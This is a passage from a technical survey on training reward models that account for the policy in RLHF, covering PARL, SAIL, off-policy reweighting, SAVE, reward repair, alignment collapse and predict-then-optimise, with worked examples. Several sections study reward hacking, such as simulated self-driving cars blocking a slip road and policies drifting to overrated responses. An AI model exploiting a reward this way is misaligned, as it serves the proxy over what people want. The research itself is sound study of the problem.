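$T_2$ is the gradient of online DPO. $T_1$ is PARL's score-function term without the inverse Hessian, and it works like an ordinary policy gradient whose reward is $F_\theta$, the log-likelihood of the label. $T_1$ therefore makes both responses in a pair more likely when the model predicts the label better than average.

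Ding and colleagues also propose training without a human labeller. After training first on an offline dataset, the model labels new pairs using its own implicit reward. If these were the only labels, the expected loss would be the entropy of the model's own predictions, and the model could lower it by becoming more confident, whether or not it was right. The offline human labels must therefore supply the information about what people want.

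The policy's influence on the pairs also makes the objective harder to optimise. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a normalising constant. The DPO objective for such policies is concave when the pairs are fixed, but when the policy generates the pairs, they can guarantee strong concavity only within a distance $B$ of the starting parameters, where $\beta B < 0.174$. Given their limit on the size of the features, the implicit rewards of any two responses then differ by at most 0.35. The guarantee therefore covers only policies whose implicit rewards give no response more than a 59% chance of being preferred to another.

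They repair this by subtracting $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ from the objective. With a large enough $\gamma$, the objective is strongly concave over the permitted range of parameters, so a simple gradient method finds its maximum. They report that this version outperforms SAIL in experiments on simulated control tasks and language models. But the proof shows only that the method finds the policy that maximizes SAIL's objective with the added penalty, and that policy need not have the highest policy value.

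*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) modifies SAIL for unreliable labels. It minimises the worst-case loss over all labellers within a fixed distance of the assumed one. The pairs still come from the policy being trained.

### Why easy comparisons can lower the loss

With the likelihood objective, a reward model can lower its loss by inducing a policy whose comparisons are easier to predict. As before, the expected loss is the entropy $H$ of the true choice probability $p^*$ plus the KL divergence between $p^*$ and the model's prediction $p_\phi$, but the average now runs over the induced policy's pairs:

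$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,p_\phi\big)\Big].$$

The reward model can therefore change the average entropy, because it changes the policy that generates the pairs.

Even a perfect reward model has an expected loss of 0.693 on a pair of equally good responses, but only 0.19 on a pair whose true rewards differ by 3. A policy that often gives bad answers alongside good ones produces more pairs with large reward differences, so the loss on its responses is lower than for a policy whose answers are all equally excellent.

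Suppose there are two responses whose true rewards differ by 3, the reference policy gives each with probability 1/2, and the reward model can represent any difference in reward. The next table compares the true reward with the reward that minimises the outer loss, assuming unlimited labels and exact policy optimisation.

| $\beta$ | Reward | Gap | Probability of the better response | Outer loss | Policy value $J$ |
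|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 3 | 95% | 0.648 | 2.36 |
| 1 | Lowest loss | 1.16 | 76% | 0.560 | 2.14 |
| 0.1 | True | 3 | Almost 100% | 0.693 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | Lowest loss | 0.15 | 82% | 0.674 | 2.43 |

The reference policy has a value of 1.5, so minimising the outer loss gives up 25% of the available improvement at $\beta = 1$ and 35% at $\beta = 0.1$. The reward class contains the true reward and the labels are unlimited, so neither misspecification nor a lack of data causes this shortfall. The same figures apply to SAIL, whose objective is identical in this example. That objective is highest at a policy other than the ground truth, although Ding and colleagues describe their procedure as converging to the ground truth.

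This also weakens the argument that standard RLHF uses an incorrect objective. If the reward class contains the true reward and the pairs cover the relevant responses, refitting on the latest pairs as if they were fixed data is a sound way to estimate the true reward.

Subtracting the entropy from the loss would not fully solve the problem. The remaining loss is zero for the true reward, but it also approaches zero for a reward that makes the policy give the worse response almost every time. Nearly all pairs then contain the same response twice, and the model correctly predicts a 50% chance for each. An outer objective based on policy value does not have this flaw, but the developer has to measure the true reward of the policy's responses, or use a substitute such as their win rate.

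### Dropping the extra term

Without the score-function term, PARL's update becomes Bradley-Terry training on pairs from the current policy, and SAIL's becomes online DPO. The true reward is then a stable solution in the two-response example. In the three-response example, whose reward class is too narrow, the weight settles at −0.29 without the term, and the policy value is 0.054, compared with a best possible value of 0.055. With the term, the weight settles at −0.22 and the policy value is 0.049, so the term does slight harm here too.

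Zeng and colleagues' language-model experiment supports the opposite conclusion. They trained a model to write tweets with positive sentiment, using the comparison likelihood as the outer objective. A rule-based program scored each tweet's sentiment, and the higher-scoring tweet won the comparison. One baseline, Partial SGD, alternated between reward and policy updates but omitted the effect of the reward on the policy. The full algorithm produced more positive tweets than Partial SGD and standard RLHF.

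The labels in this experiment had no random noise, so the entropy term that causes the problem above was almost absent. Human labels are much noisier. The extra term may also have helped the policy explore, because the reward model learns more from pairs of tweets that clearly differ in sentiment than from pairs of similar tweets. The comparison does not completely isolate the extra term's effect, since the full algorithm also trains a second policy.

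Ding and colleagues report that SAIL outperformed DPO and several iterative methods. Its advantage over DPO trained on a fixed dataset could come entirely from the new responses, which online DPO also uses. To measure the effect of $T_1$, a developer would need to compare SAIL with online DPO using the same number of noisy human labels and the same KL penalty.

### Cost, assumptions and scale

| Method | Derivatives | Work per reward update | Main assumption about the policy | Largest test |
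|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | Second-order (approximated in the experiments) | Many policy steps | Unique optimum, invertible Hessian, near convergence | Simulated robots |
| Shen and colleagues | First-order | Many policy steps | Near-optimal policy from the inner loop | Simulations of games, RLHF and incentive design |
| Zeng and colleagues | First-order | One step for each of two policies | Unique optimum, invertible Hessian | Language model with four layers |
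| SAIL | First-order | One step on a single model | Policy class contains the induced policy | Language models with up to 8 billion parameters |

The assumption that the Hessian is invertible is a strong one. Zeng and colleagues never compute the Hessian, but their theory requires it to be invertible at every value of the policy's parameters, and PARL makes a similar assumption. Zeng and colleagues use one logit for each action, and adding the same number to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged. The Hessian therefore always has a direction with no curvature, so it is never invertible. Fixing one logit per state removes that direction, but the Hessian can still fail to be invertible. In the two-response example, $V$ curves upwards at the start of training and downwards at the optimum, so its second derivative must be zero somewhere in between.

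In language models, many parameter settings can produce nearly the same policy, so the optimal parameters are also unlikely to be unique. A regulariser can make the best policy unique, but not the parameters that produce it. Zeng and colleagues' theory does not cover their tweet experiment, because the experiment uses neural networks and sets the entropy bonus to zero.

SAIL scales best because it has no inner problem to solve. Its extra term needs no responses or labels beyond those for online DPO, and Ding and colleagues describe the computational overhead as minimal. But SAIL has no separate reward model that the developer could reuse for other policies. The other methods in the table do, though their largest language-model test, leaving aside any in Shen and colleagues' simulations, used networks with only four layers.

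## Reward models retrained as the policy changes

A developer can avoid hypergradients by keeping the Bradley-Terry loss and refitting the reward model as the policy changes. In each round, the developer trains the policy on the current reward model, asks people to compare the new policy's responses, and refits the reward model to their choices.

The pairs now come from the policy, as in the policy-aware gradient, but the loss still discounts errors on pairs with large reward gaps.

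### When the loop does not settle

In the three-response example, the reward $r = wf$ can only favour longer or shorter responses. At $\beta = 1$, the loop settles close to the best policy value that rewards of this form allow.

At $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ never settles if each refit uses only the latest comparisons. Starting from the reference policy, successive refits give $w$ = −0.43, 0.92 and −2, after which $w$ alternates between 1 and −2. The policy switches between almost always giving $a$ and almost always giving $c$, the worst response. When the policy mostly gives $a$, the informative comparisons are mostly between $a$ and $b$, and people prefer $b$, the longer one. The refit therefore rewards length, and the policy moves to $c$. The next comparisons are mostly between $c$ and $b$, so the refit penalises length again. Each reward model predicts the latest choices well but is wrong about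 the responses the policy gives next.

Keeping the old comparisons prevents this. Each new batch then changes the fit less, and the loop eventually settles near $w = -0.08$. The policy value there is 0.13, about the best possible for this class.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Every round of the loop needs new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones instead. If both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, an average over the current policy's pairs equals a weighted average over the recorded pairs, with weights

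$$\omega(x,y,y') = \frac{\pi(y|x)\,\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}.$$

The probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ does not depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of the comparison's weight. The developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight and refits the reward model.

With unlimited data and full coverage, the weights matter only if the reward class is misspecified.

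With finite data, the weights add noise. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss that is proportional to the largest weight $W$ and, for typical reward classes, shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of comparisons $n$. Doubling $W$ therefore requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

A simple model shows how quickly the noise grows. Suppose the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is normally distributed over responses from the reference policy, and the KL divergence is $k$ for every prompt. The average squared weight is then $e^{4k}$, so $n$ weighted comparisons are about as informative as $n/e^{4k}$ unweighted ones. The experiments used 278,496 comparisons, and some runs reached divergences in the tens. At a divergence of 1, that many comparisons would be about as informative as 5,100 unweighted ones, and at a divergence of 3, they would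 be less informative than two.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights. They replace the ratio $\omega$ with $\omega/(0.9 + 0.1\,\omega)$, which cannot exceed 10, and raise the result to the power 0.001, so no comparison's weight can exceed 1.0023. A pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to produce than the reference policy keeps about 90% of its weight. So the refitted reward model minimises almost the same loss as before.

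The policies still improved. In the main experiments, a gold reward model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with PPO to summarise Reddit posts beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The new method raised this to 71.4% with one refit and 73.6% with two, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with two refits. The extra reward training lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

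Most of the gain from the first refit probably comes from a change to the KL penalty, which the method measures from the latest policy instead of the original reference after each refit. In single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and the full method with one refit won 68.6%. The 1.1-point difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs in the main experiment. Increasing the power from 0.001 to 0.03, which makes the weights much less equal, did not consistently help either.

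The new penalty lets the policy move further from the original reference. With exact optimisation and an unchanged reward, a second round multiplies the first round's policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ again:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/2)}.$$

Two rounds therefore give the same policy as one round with $\beta$ halved. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary PPO also improved the gold score, but less than the full method did. Training in stages may help the optimiser, but the experiments provide little evidence that the weights themselves help.

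### Updating the reward without human labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model during policy training with no labels from people or from another judge. Their method, SAVE, treats the policy as a source of difficult examples. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward model's loss on the policy's responses, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\,\max_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{R}(\phi,\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

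The policy is meant to produce responses on which the reward model does badly, and the reward model then reduces its loss on them. In practice, the policy is still trained to maximise reward. Wang and colleagues argue that maximising reward also increases $\mathcal{R}$, but their proof assumes most of this conclusion. It requires that each policy update raises the average squared reward error, that the loss rises with this error, and that the KL penalty does not cancel the effect.

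To check when the first assumption holds, we write the learned reward as $r^* + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error. As $1/\beta$ increases, the average of any quantity $g$ under the induced policy changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r^*+\epsilon,\,g)$. For $g = \epsilon$, this rate is $\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon) + \mathrm{Cov}(r^*,\epsilon)$, so optimisation raises the average error when errors are unrelated to true quality. For $g = \epsilon^2$, the rate depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed and independent of true quality, optimisation shifts their average but not their spread, and comparisons cannot reveal a shift that all responses share. But a few badly overrated responses, like the invented citations in the earlier example, become more visible as the policy gives them more often.

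SAVE adds a second output to the reward model, the value head $V(x)$, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. The policy writes 16 responses. Those that score at least $V(x)$ count as good and the rest as bad. The update drops responses that score too close to $V(x)$. At first a score must differ from $V(x)$ by at least 1.1, but this threshold falls to zero by the middle of training. With one good response $y^+$ and one bad response $y^-$, the loss is

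$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - V\big) - \log\sigma\big(V - r(y^-)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $V$ as the opponent and with the reward model's own scores as the labels.

When several responses are good, the loss also pulls their scores together. In one of the paper's examples, the answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" score 7.47 and 7.72, and $V$ is 5.38. The update raises the first score and lowers the second, which is reasonable because both answers are correct. A simpler baseline that treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as winner and loser would widen the gap.

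### What can correct the reward

SAVE's labels depend only on the reward model's scores, so they contain no new information about what people prefer. Any improvement must come from making better use of what the model has already learned. If the model's confident judgements are mostly right and its mistakes are scattered, training on those judgements can correct some of the mistakes, because the model uses shared parameters to score similar responses. But it does not correct consistent mistakes. In the invented-citation example, the flawed responses always score above average. Once the threshold is low enough to admit both flawed and ordinary responses, SAVE labels the flawed ones good and the ordinary ones bad, which strengthens the error.

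The results depend heavily on how SAVE chooses the dividing line $V$. Wang and colleagues started from a public 3-billion-parameter reward model with an average accuracy of 76.0% on six benchmarks. SAVE raised this to 77.3% with responses from one policy and 76.7% with responses from another. Further training on a fixed preference dataset gave 76.4%. When they replaced $V$ with the average score of the 16 responses in each group, accuracy fell to about 69%. A group's average nearly always divides it into good and bad responses, even if all the responses are equally good, whereas a learned $V$ can place the whole group on one side.

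With responses from a frozen policy, the results were 76.5% and 76.4%, compared with 77.3% and 76.7% when the policy kept training. Continued training therefore explains at most part of a small gain, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs.

The improved reward model also trained better policies, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate was 50.0% before reinforcement learning, 51.7% after GRPO with the original reward model, and 54.2% after GRPO with the improved one. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the rates were 31.9%, 30.2% and 33.9%. These judgements are an outside check that the training lacks, although they come from a language model. The reward model's accuracy on PPE Preference, the benchmark most directly about preferences, rose by only 0.2 points with one policy and fell by 0.9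 with the other.

### Repairing a reward with targeted comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect new labels on the behaviour that optimisation produces. They start from a hand-written reward, $r_0$, and use comparisons to learn a correction, $g$, which gives the repaired reward $r_0 + g$. In each round, they train a policy on the repaired reward, collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and refit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

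In the invented-citation example, such comparisons would expose the error at once, because about 96% of the pairs would contain one flawed and one ordinary response, compared with 0.2% when both responses come from the reference policy.

$g$ can correct a misranked pair by raising the preferred behaviour's reward or lowering the other's, and the comparisons do not determine which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect handwritten rewards to be too high for bad behaviour more often than too low for good behaviour, so they add two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One keeps $g$ small on both behaviours in any pair that $r_0$ already ranks correctly. The other keeps $g$ small on the preferred behaviour in a misranked pair, so the correction mainly lowers the other behaviour's reward. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so $g$ can eventually depart from this assumption if the data contradict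 it.

They prove a regret bound for a version that explores more. Among the policies that could still be optimal, this version finds the two whose difference is most informative. It compares that pair unless the difference between the optimised and reference policies is nearly as informative, in which case it compares those two instead. If the true reward is linear in $d$ known features and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, total regret after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $d\sqrt{T}$, and average regret per round to $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The constant of proportionality includes the inverse slope of the logistic function at the largest possible reward, so it grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

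Finding the most informative policies is impractical with neural networks, so the experiments always compare the optimised policy with the reference. The regret bound does not cover this version. A separate theorem guarantees that once the optimised policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but not that it is better. The guarantee requires every pair of behaviours to have a noiseless label based on how far each falls short of optimal, and the repaired reward to agree with every label. A policy worse than the reference would lose some comparison, and the repaired reward would have to reflect that loss.

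Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid world. In the traffic task, the handwritten reward was the cars' average speed, and self-driving cars optimised for it blocked a slip road, which stopped other cars from joining the motorway. Within the label budget, the method matched or beat every baseline, including methods that learned the whole reward from comparisons, and it also did so with a randomly initialised reference policy. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss alone, results were worse and less stable in all four tasks. But when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually declined.

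The evidence comes from three runs per task with simulated labels, and none of the tasks involves language. Reward models for language models also aren't usually handwritten rules that give too much reward in a few cases, so the two extra penalties may suit them less well than the choice of comparisons does.

### How the policy steers the reward

Retraining on the policy's responses gives the policy influence over its future reward. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this influence by making the policy's parameters $\theta$ the outer variable and the reward model's parameters $\phi$ the inner one, the reverse of the order in PARL. The fitted reward is $\phi^*(\theta)$, which minimises the average loss $\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(y;\phi)]$ on the policy's responses, and the policy maximises

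$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Ordinary policy training holds $\phi^*$ fixed. The full derivative adds the effect of $\theta$ on $\phi^*$, which equals $\bar g^\top\,d\phi^*/d\theta$, where $\bar g = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]$ is the direction that raises the policy's average score fastest. The implicit function theorem, which PARL also uses, gives

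$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\phi\ell(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top\Big],$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\phi$. The extra term therefore has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, and the policy that accounts for it effectively maximises

$$\tilde r(y) = r_{\phi^*}(y) - \bar g^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\ell(y).$$

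The second part is the steering term. It measures how much training the reward model on $y$ would raise the policy's average score.

The squared-error case shows why a policy that anticipates its influence on the reward can behave better. Suppose people could report each response's true reward as a number, and the reward model fits these numbers by least squares and includes an adjustable constant. At the best fit, the average error on the policy's responses is zero, so $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r^*]$ for every policy. $F$ is then the true policy value, and the steering term turns the gradient of the learned reward into the gradient of the true one.

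The argument fails for comparisons because they cannot determine the constant. In the three-response example, if responses from the uniform reference policy are compared with one another, the steering term is 0.31 for $a$, 0.07 for $b$ and −0.38 for $c$. Writing the feature as $f = -2, -1, 0$ instead of $0, 1, 2$ leaves every predicted choice the same but flips all three signs. Fixing the constant, for instance by requiring reference responses to average zero, would remove the ambiguity, but the formulas Gauthier and colleagues give for comparisons do not fix it.

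Ignoring the steering term leads to what they call alignment collapse. The policy moves to responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the policy is moving to other overrated responses. The loop at $\beta = 0.1$, which alternates between $a$ and $c$, is a small example. Their simulations suggest the same causes. Standard retraining stayed far from the best policy when the reward model was a small network trained on the 50 most recent examples. Using a larger network or keeping all past data largely solved the problem, but a buffer of 500 examples did not reliably help.

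### Testing the steering correction

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximate steering term to the reward. Computing $H^{-1}$ is impractical, so they replace it with the identity matrix and consider only the effect of training on a response on that response's own score. For squared error, the correction becomes

$$-\big(r_\phi(y) - r^*(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2,$$

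which lowers the scores of overrated responses. This version requires the true reward, which a developer does not have. A second version uses the change in a response's score since the previous reward update as a substitute. If retraining has just lowered the score, the response was probably overrated.

In the language-model test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight short responses to each of 500 prompts and learned from the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen copy of the same starting model supplied the preferences. Gauthier and colleagues then compared the trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using a Qwen model as the judge.

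| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-preference version against standard retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Score-change version against standard retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| True-preference version against score-change version | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

A developer could use only the score-change version, and its advantage is uncertain. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided), and each model comes from a single training run.

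The larger gain may have come from preventing damage to the model's answers during training, a simpler explanation than steering. The frozen model's preferences depended on the probability it assigned to each response, so the true-preference version gave the policy extra information about what its starting model would write. That information could act like a stronger KL penalty. A comparison with the starting model would help test this explanation, but the reported results do not include one. The language-model test also did not include a larger reward model or training on all past comparisons, the two simpler changes that largely prevented collapse in the simulations.

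## When to keep the maximum-likelihood reward model

Policy-aware training has drawbacks even when it works as intended, and in some conditions an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit gives better policies. The clearest results come from operations research, where companies have long predicted quantities such as demand or travel times and passed the predictions to an optimiser.

### Predicting the inputs to an optimiser

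A delivery company might predict the travel time on every road and then compute the fastest route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging such predictions by the route they lead to. Let $c$ be the true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted ones, and $w^*(\hat c)$ the decision that looks cheapest under the prediction. Their SPO loss is the extra cost of acting on the prediction:

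$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

Suppose two roads take 10 and 12 minutes. Predictions of 20 and 30 minutes are far off, but the driver still takes the faster road, so the SPO loss is zero. Predictions of 11.1 and 11 minutes are much closer to the truth, but the driver takes the slower road, so the SPO loss is 2 minutes. Training a prediction model on losses like this is called decision-focused learning.

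The SPO loss is hard to minimise because it stays flat until the chosen road changes and then jumps. It also needs a rule for ties, since a model that predicts zero cost everywhere makes all decisions look equally good. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) uses a variant whose tie-breaking rule discourages such trivial predictions.

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace the loss with a convex upper bound, SPO+. To see why the bound holds, write $c^\top w^*(\hat c)$ as $(c - 2\hat c)^\top w^*(\hat c) + 2\hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)$. The first part is at most its maximum over the set $S$ of possible decisions. The second is at most $2\hat c^\top w^*(c)$, because no decision is cheaper than $w^*(\hat c)$ under the predicted costs. Therefore

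$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) \;\le\; \max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - c^\top w^*(c).$$

If the cost distribution is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean, minimising SPO+ also minimises the SPO loss. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu, 2021) gives bounds by which a small excess in SPO+ implies a small excess in the SPO loss.

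In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, the benefit of SPO+ generally grew as the model became more misspecified. A linear model trained with SPO+ beat a much more flexible random forest, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear.

### Why fitting first can be better

Maximum likelihood becomes the better method when the model class is correct. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of using past data. Estimate-then-optimise fits a probability model by maximum likelihood and then finds the best decision for that model. Integrated estimation chooses the parameters whose decision would have had the lowest loss on the past data.

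For example, a bakery might lose 1 on each unsold loaf and 9 on each loaf it runs short. The best quantity to bake is then the one that demand exceeds on 10% of days. If demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 loaves, the best quantity is 2.303 times the mean, or 230 loaves. The bakery correctly assumes that the distribution is exponential but does not know its mean.

Maximum likelihood multiplies the average demand over all past days by 2.303. Integrated estimation finds the quantity that demand exceeded on 10% of past days. Both estimates approach 230 as the number of days $n$ grows, but their variance is about $53{,}000/n$ for maximum likelihood and $90{,}000/n$ for integrated estimation. Integrated estimation therefore needs about 70% more data to reach the same expected regret.

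The general argument starts from a second-order expansion. If $\hat\theta$ is close to the true parameters $\theta_0$, the regret is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $H$ describes how expected cost curves around its minimum. $H$ is the same for both methods, so only the spread of $\hat\theta$ matters. By the Cramér-Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible covariance in large samples, in every direction at once. An estimator that concentrates on the directions most important to the decision therefore cannot beat it even there. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the probability of exceeding any given regret is no higher for estimate-then-optimise than for integrated estimation.

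Now suppose demand is really uniform between 0 and 200. The mean is still 100, so maximum likelihood still leads the bakery to bake 230 loaves, although it can never sell more than 200 and the best quantity is 180. The error costs about 40 a day, and more data cannot reduce it. Integrated estimation approaches 180 despite using the same wrong model. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that under misspecification the limiting regret of estimate-then-optimise is at least as large as that of integrated estimation.

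Between these cases, the better method depends on the amount of data. If the exponential model is almost right, expected regret from sampling error after $n$ days of data is about $265/n$ for maximum likelihood and $450/n$ for integrated estimation. If the model's small error adds another 1 a day to the cost of using maximum likelihood, out of a total of about 230, integrated estimation becomes better after about 185 days.

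*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) studies this intermediate range, which earlier theory largely left out. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that the integrated approach improves the two largest terms of the regret when the model is misspecified, but the traditional fit can be better when the model is nearly correct.

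### From costs to preferences

The efficiency argument carries over to preference data when the reward class contains $r^*$ and has a fixed number of parameters, which the labelled pairs can identify. The variance formula for regret derived earlier then becomes a quadratic in the parameter error. The Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary likelihood model, so the Cramér-Rao bound applies to it. Maximum likelihood therefore has the lowest large-sample regret among well-behaved estimators that use the same labels. This follows from standard theory, but Elmachtoub and colleagues do not prove it for preferences.

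If the true rewards in the three-response example are changed to 0, 1 and 2, the reward model $r = wf$ is exactly right at $w = 1$. As before, 90% of labels compare $a$ with $b$ and 10% compare $b$ with $c$. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy rarely gives $a$, so a policy-aware fit that reweights the labelled pairs to match the policy relies mostly on the rare comparisons of $b$ with $c$. This fit needs about 7.8 times as many labels as maximum likelihood for the same precision.

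With the original true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, the same kind of reweighting gives $w \approx -0.135$ and a policy value of 0.036, compared with −0.44 for maximum likelihood. With 1,000 labels, reweighting increases regret by only about 0.007 when the class is correct and reduces it by 0.48 when the class is wrong, so a developer in this position should reweight.

Reweighting requires many more labels for a language model. Under the simple model used earlier for Ackermann and colleagues' weights, a policy at a divergence of 1 from the reference requires about 55 times as many labels for the same precision. The weights are then worthwhile only if misspecification is severe or the dataset is very large.

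Comparing the two fits also helps a developer decide whether the class is misspecified. If the class is correct, both fits estimate the same parameters and should differ only by sampling error, which is the idea behind the Hausman test in econometrics. In the misspecified example, the two fits give weights of 0.71 and −0.135, and this difference is far larger than sampling error with 1,000 labels. The test cannot detect errors on pairs that nobody labeled.

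Beyond this simple case, the comparison is only an analogy. The bakery can use past demand to calculate what any quantity would have cost. Developers cannot calculate a new policy's true reward from recorded comparisons, so they must estimate it with weights or new labels, which adds noise that the theorem does not include. However, the theorem's conditions also imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has variables, and that the curvature matrix is invertible. Large reward networks have many parameter settings that give the same scores, and developers usually stop training before reaching the maximum likelihood.

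The efficiency result concerns the loss, and leaves the developer free to choose better pairs, as PILAF does.

### Neural rewards and the strength of the penalty

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that has to learn which features determine the reward. A random Gaussian vector $x$ stands for a prompt and response, and the true reward depends only on the position of $x$ along one hidden direction. Each label $y$ is the true reward plus bounded noise. The network's first layer learns the direction, and a regression then fits the second layer. The regression weights each sample by $e^{y/\beta}$ to emphasise the high-reward responses that the policy will produce more often.

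They bound the gap in true reward between a target policy and the policy induced by the fitted reward. Part of the gap comes from using a different $\beta$ from the target's and from excluding extreme inputs. The rest is the learning error. If the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, this error is at most proportional to

$$D\left[\beta^{-1.75}\Big(\frac1N+\varepsilon\Big) + \beta^{-1.375}\,(T\delta)^{-1/4}\right],$$

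where $N$ is the number of neurons, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the hidden direction, $T$ is the number of samples in the regression, and the bound fails with probability at most $4\delta$. $D$ measures how well the weighted samples cover the policies between the ideal one and the fitted one.

Halving $\beta$ therefore multiplies the first term by 3.4. Keeping the second term constant requires about 45 times as many samples, even if $D$ does not change.

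A second version computes the weights from an existing reward model instead of the labels, which is closer to practice. The powers of $\beta$ in the two terms are then $-(1+k/2)$ and $-(1+k/4)$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions that the network's features span. With $k = 10$, halving $\beta$ multiplies the first term by 64, and keeping the second term the same size requires about 16,000 times as many samples. These are upper bounds and may be very loose, but they show how an imperfect reward model can worsen the drawbacks of exponential weighting.

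Higuchi and colleagues recommend choosing $\beta$ from the values at which the bound on the learning error is acceptable, even if the target policy calls for a smaller one. They also find that the first layer should learn with gentler weighting than the second. Very strong weighting would concentrate the first layer's training on a few misleading samples before the network has found the hidden direction, but nearly equal weights would make that direction harder to detect. They show that a moderate, fixed $\beta$ is enough for the first layer, however many dimensions the input has. The developer can then strengthen the weighting for the second layer by lowering $\beta$.

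Noisy labels also raise the fitted reward above the true one, because weighting by $e^{y/\beta}$ favours samples with positive noise. Their model assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere, so the increase is constant and cancels in the policy. But human disagreement varies between responses. At $\beta = 0.1$, noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 raises a response's fitted reward by 0.40, while noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 raises it by 0.03. This difference would make the noisier response about 40 times too likely relative to the less noisy one.

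The analysis supports the case for maximum likelihood by estimating how quickly the disadvantage of policy-aware weighting could grow as the penalty weakens. It uses numerical labels and weighted least squares, so its result does not cover Bradley-Terry training, and it does not compare weighted and unweighted fits.

### What the likelihood should cover

Some apparent failures of maximum likelihood come from training the model to predict too much. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that write several programs and must decide which to run. One approach is to predict each program's whole execution log and then judge the prediction.

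Their Proposition 3.6 gives a case in which this approach always picks the worse program. Each log contains one bit for success and $d$ irrelevant bits. The better program succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but the irrelevant bits are 1 in 10% of cases for the better program and 90% for the worse. The model has only one adjustable rate per program, which it must use for every bit. With $d = 10$, maximum likelihood sets the rates to

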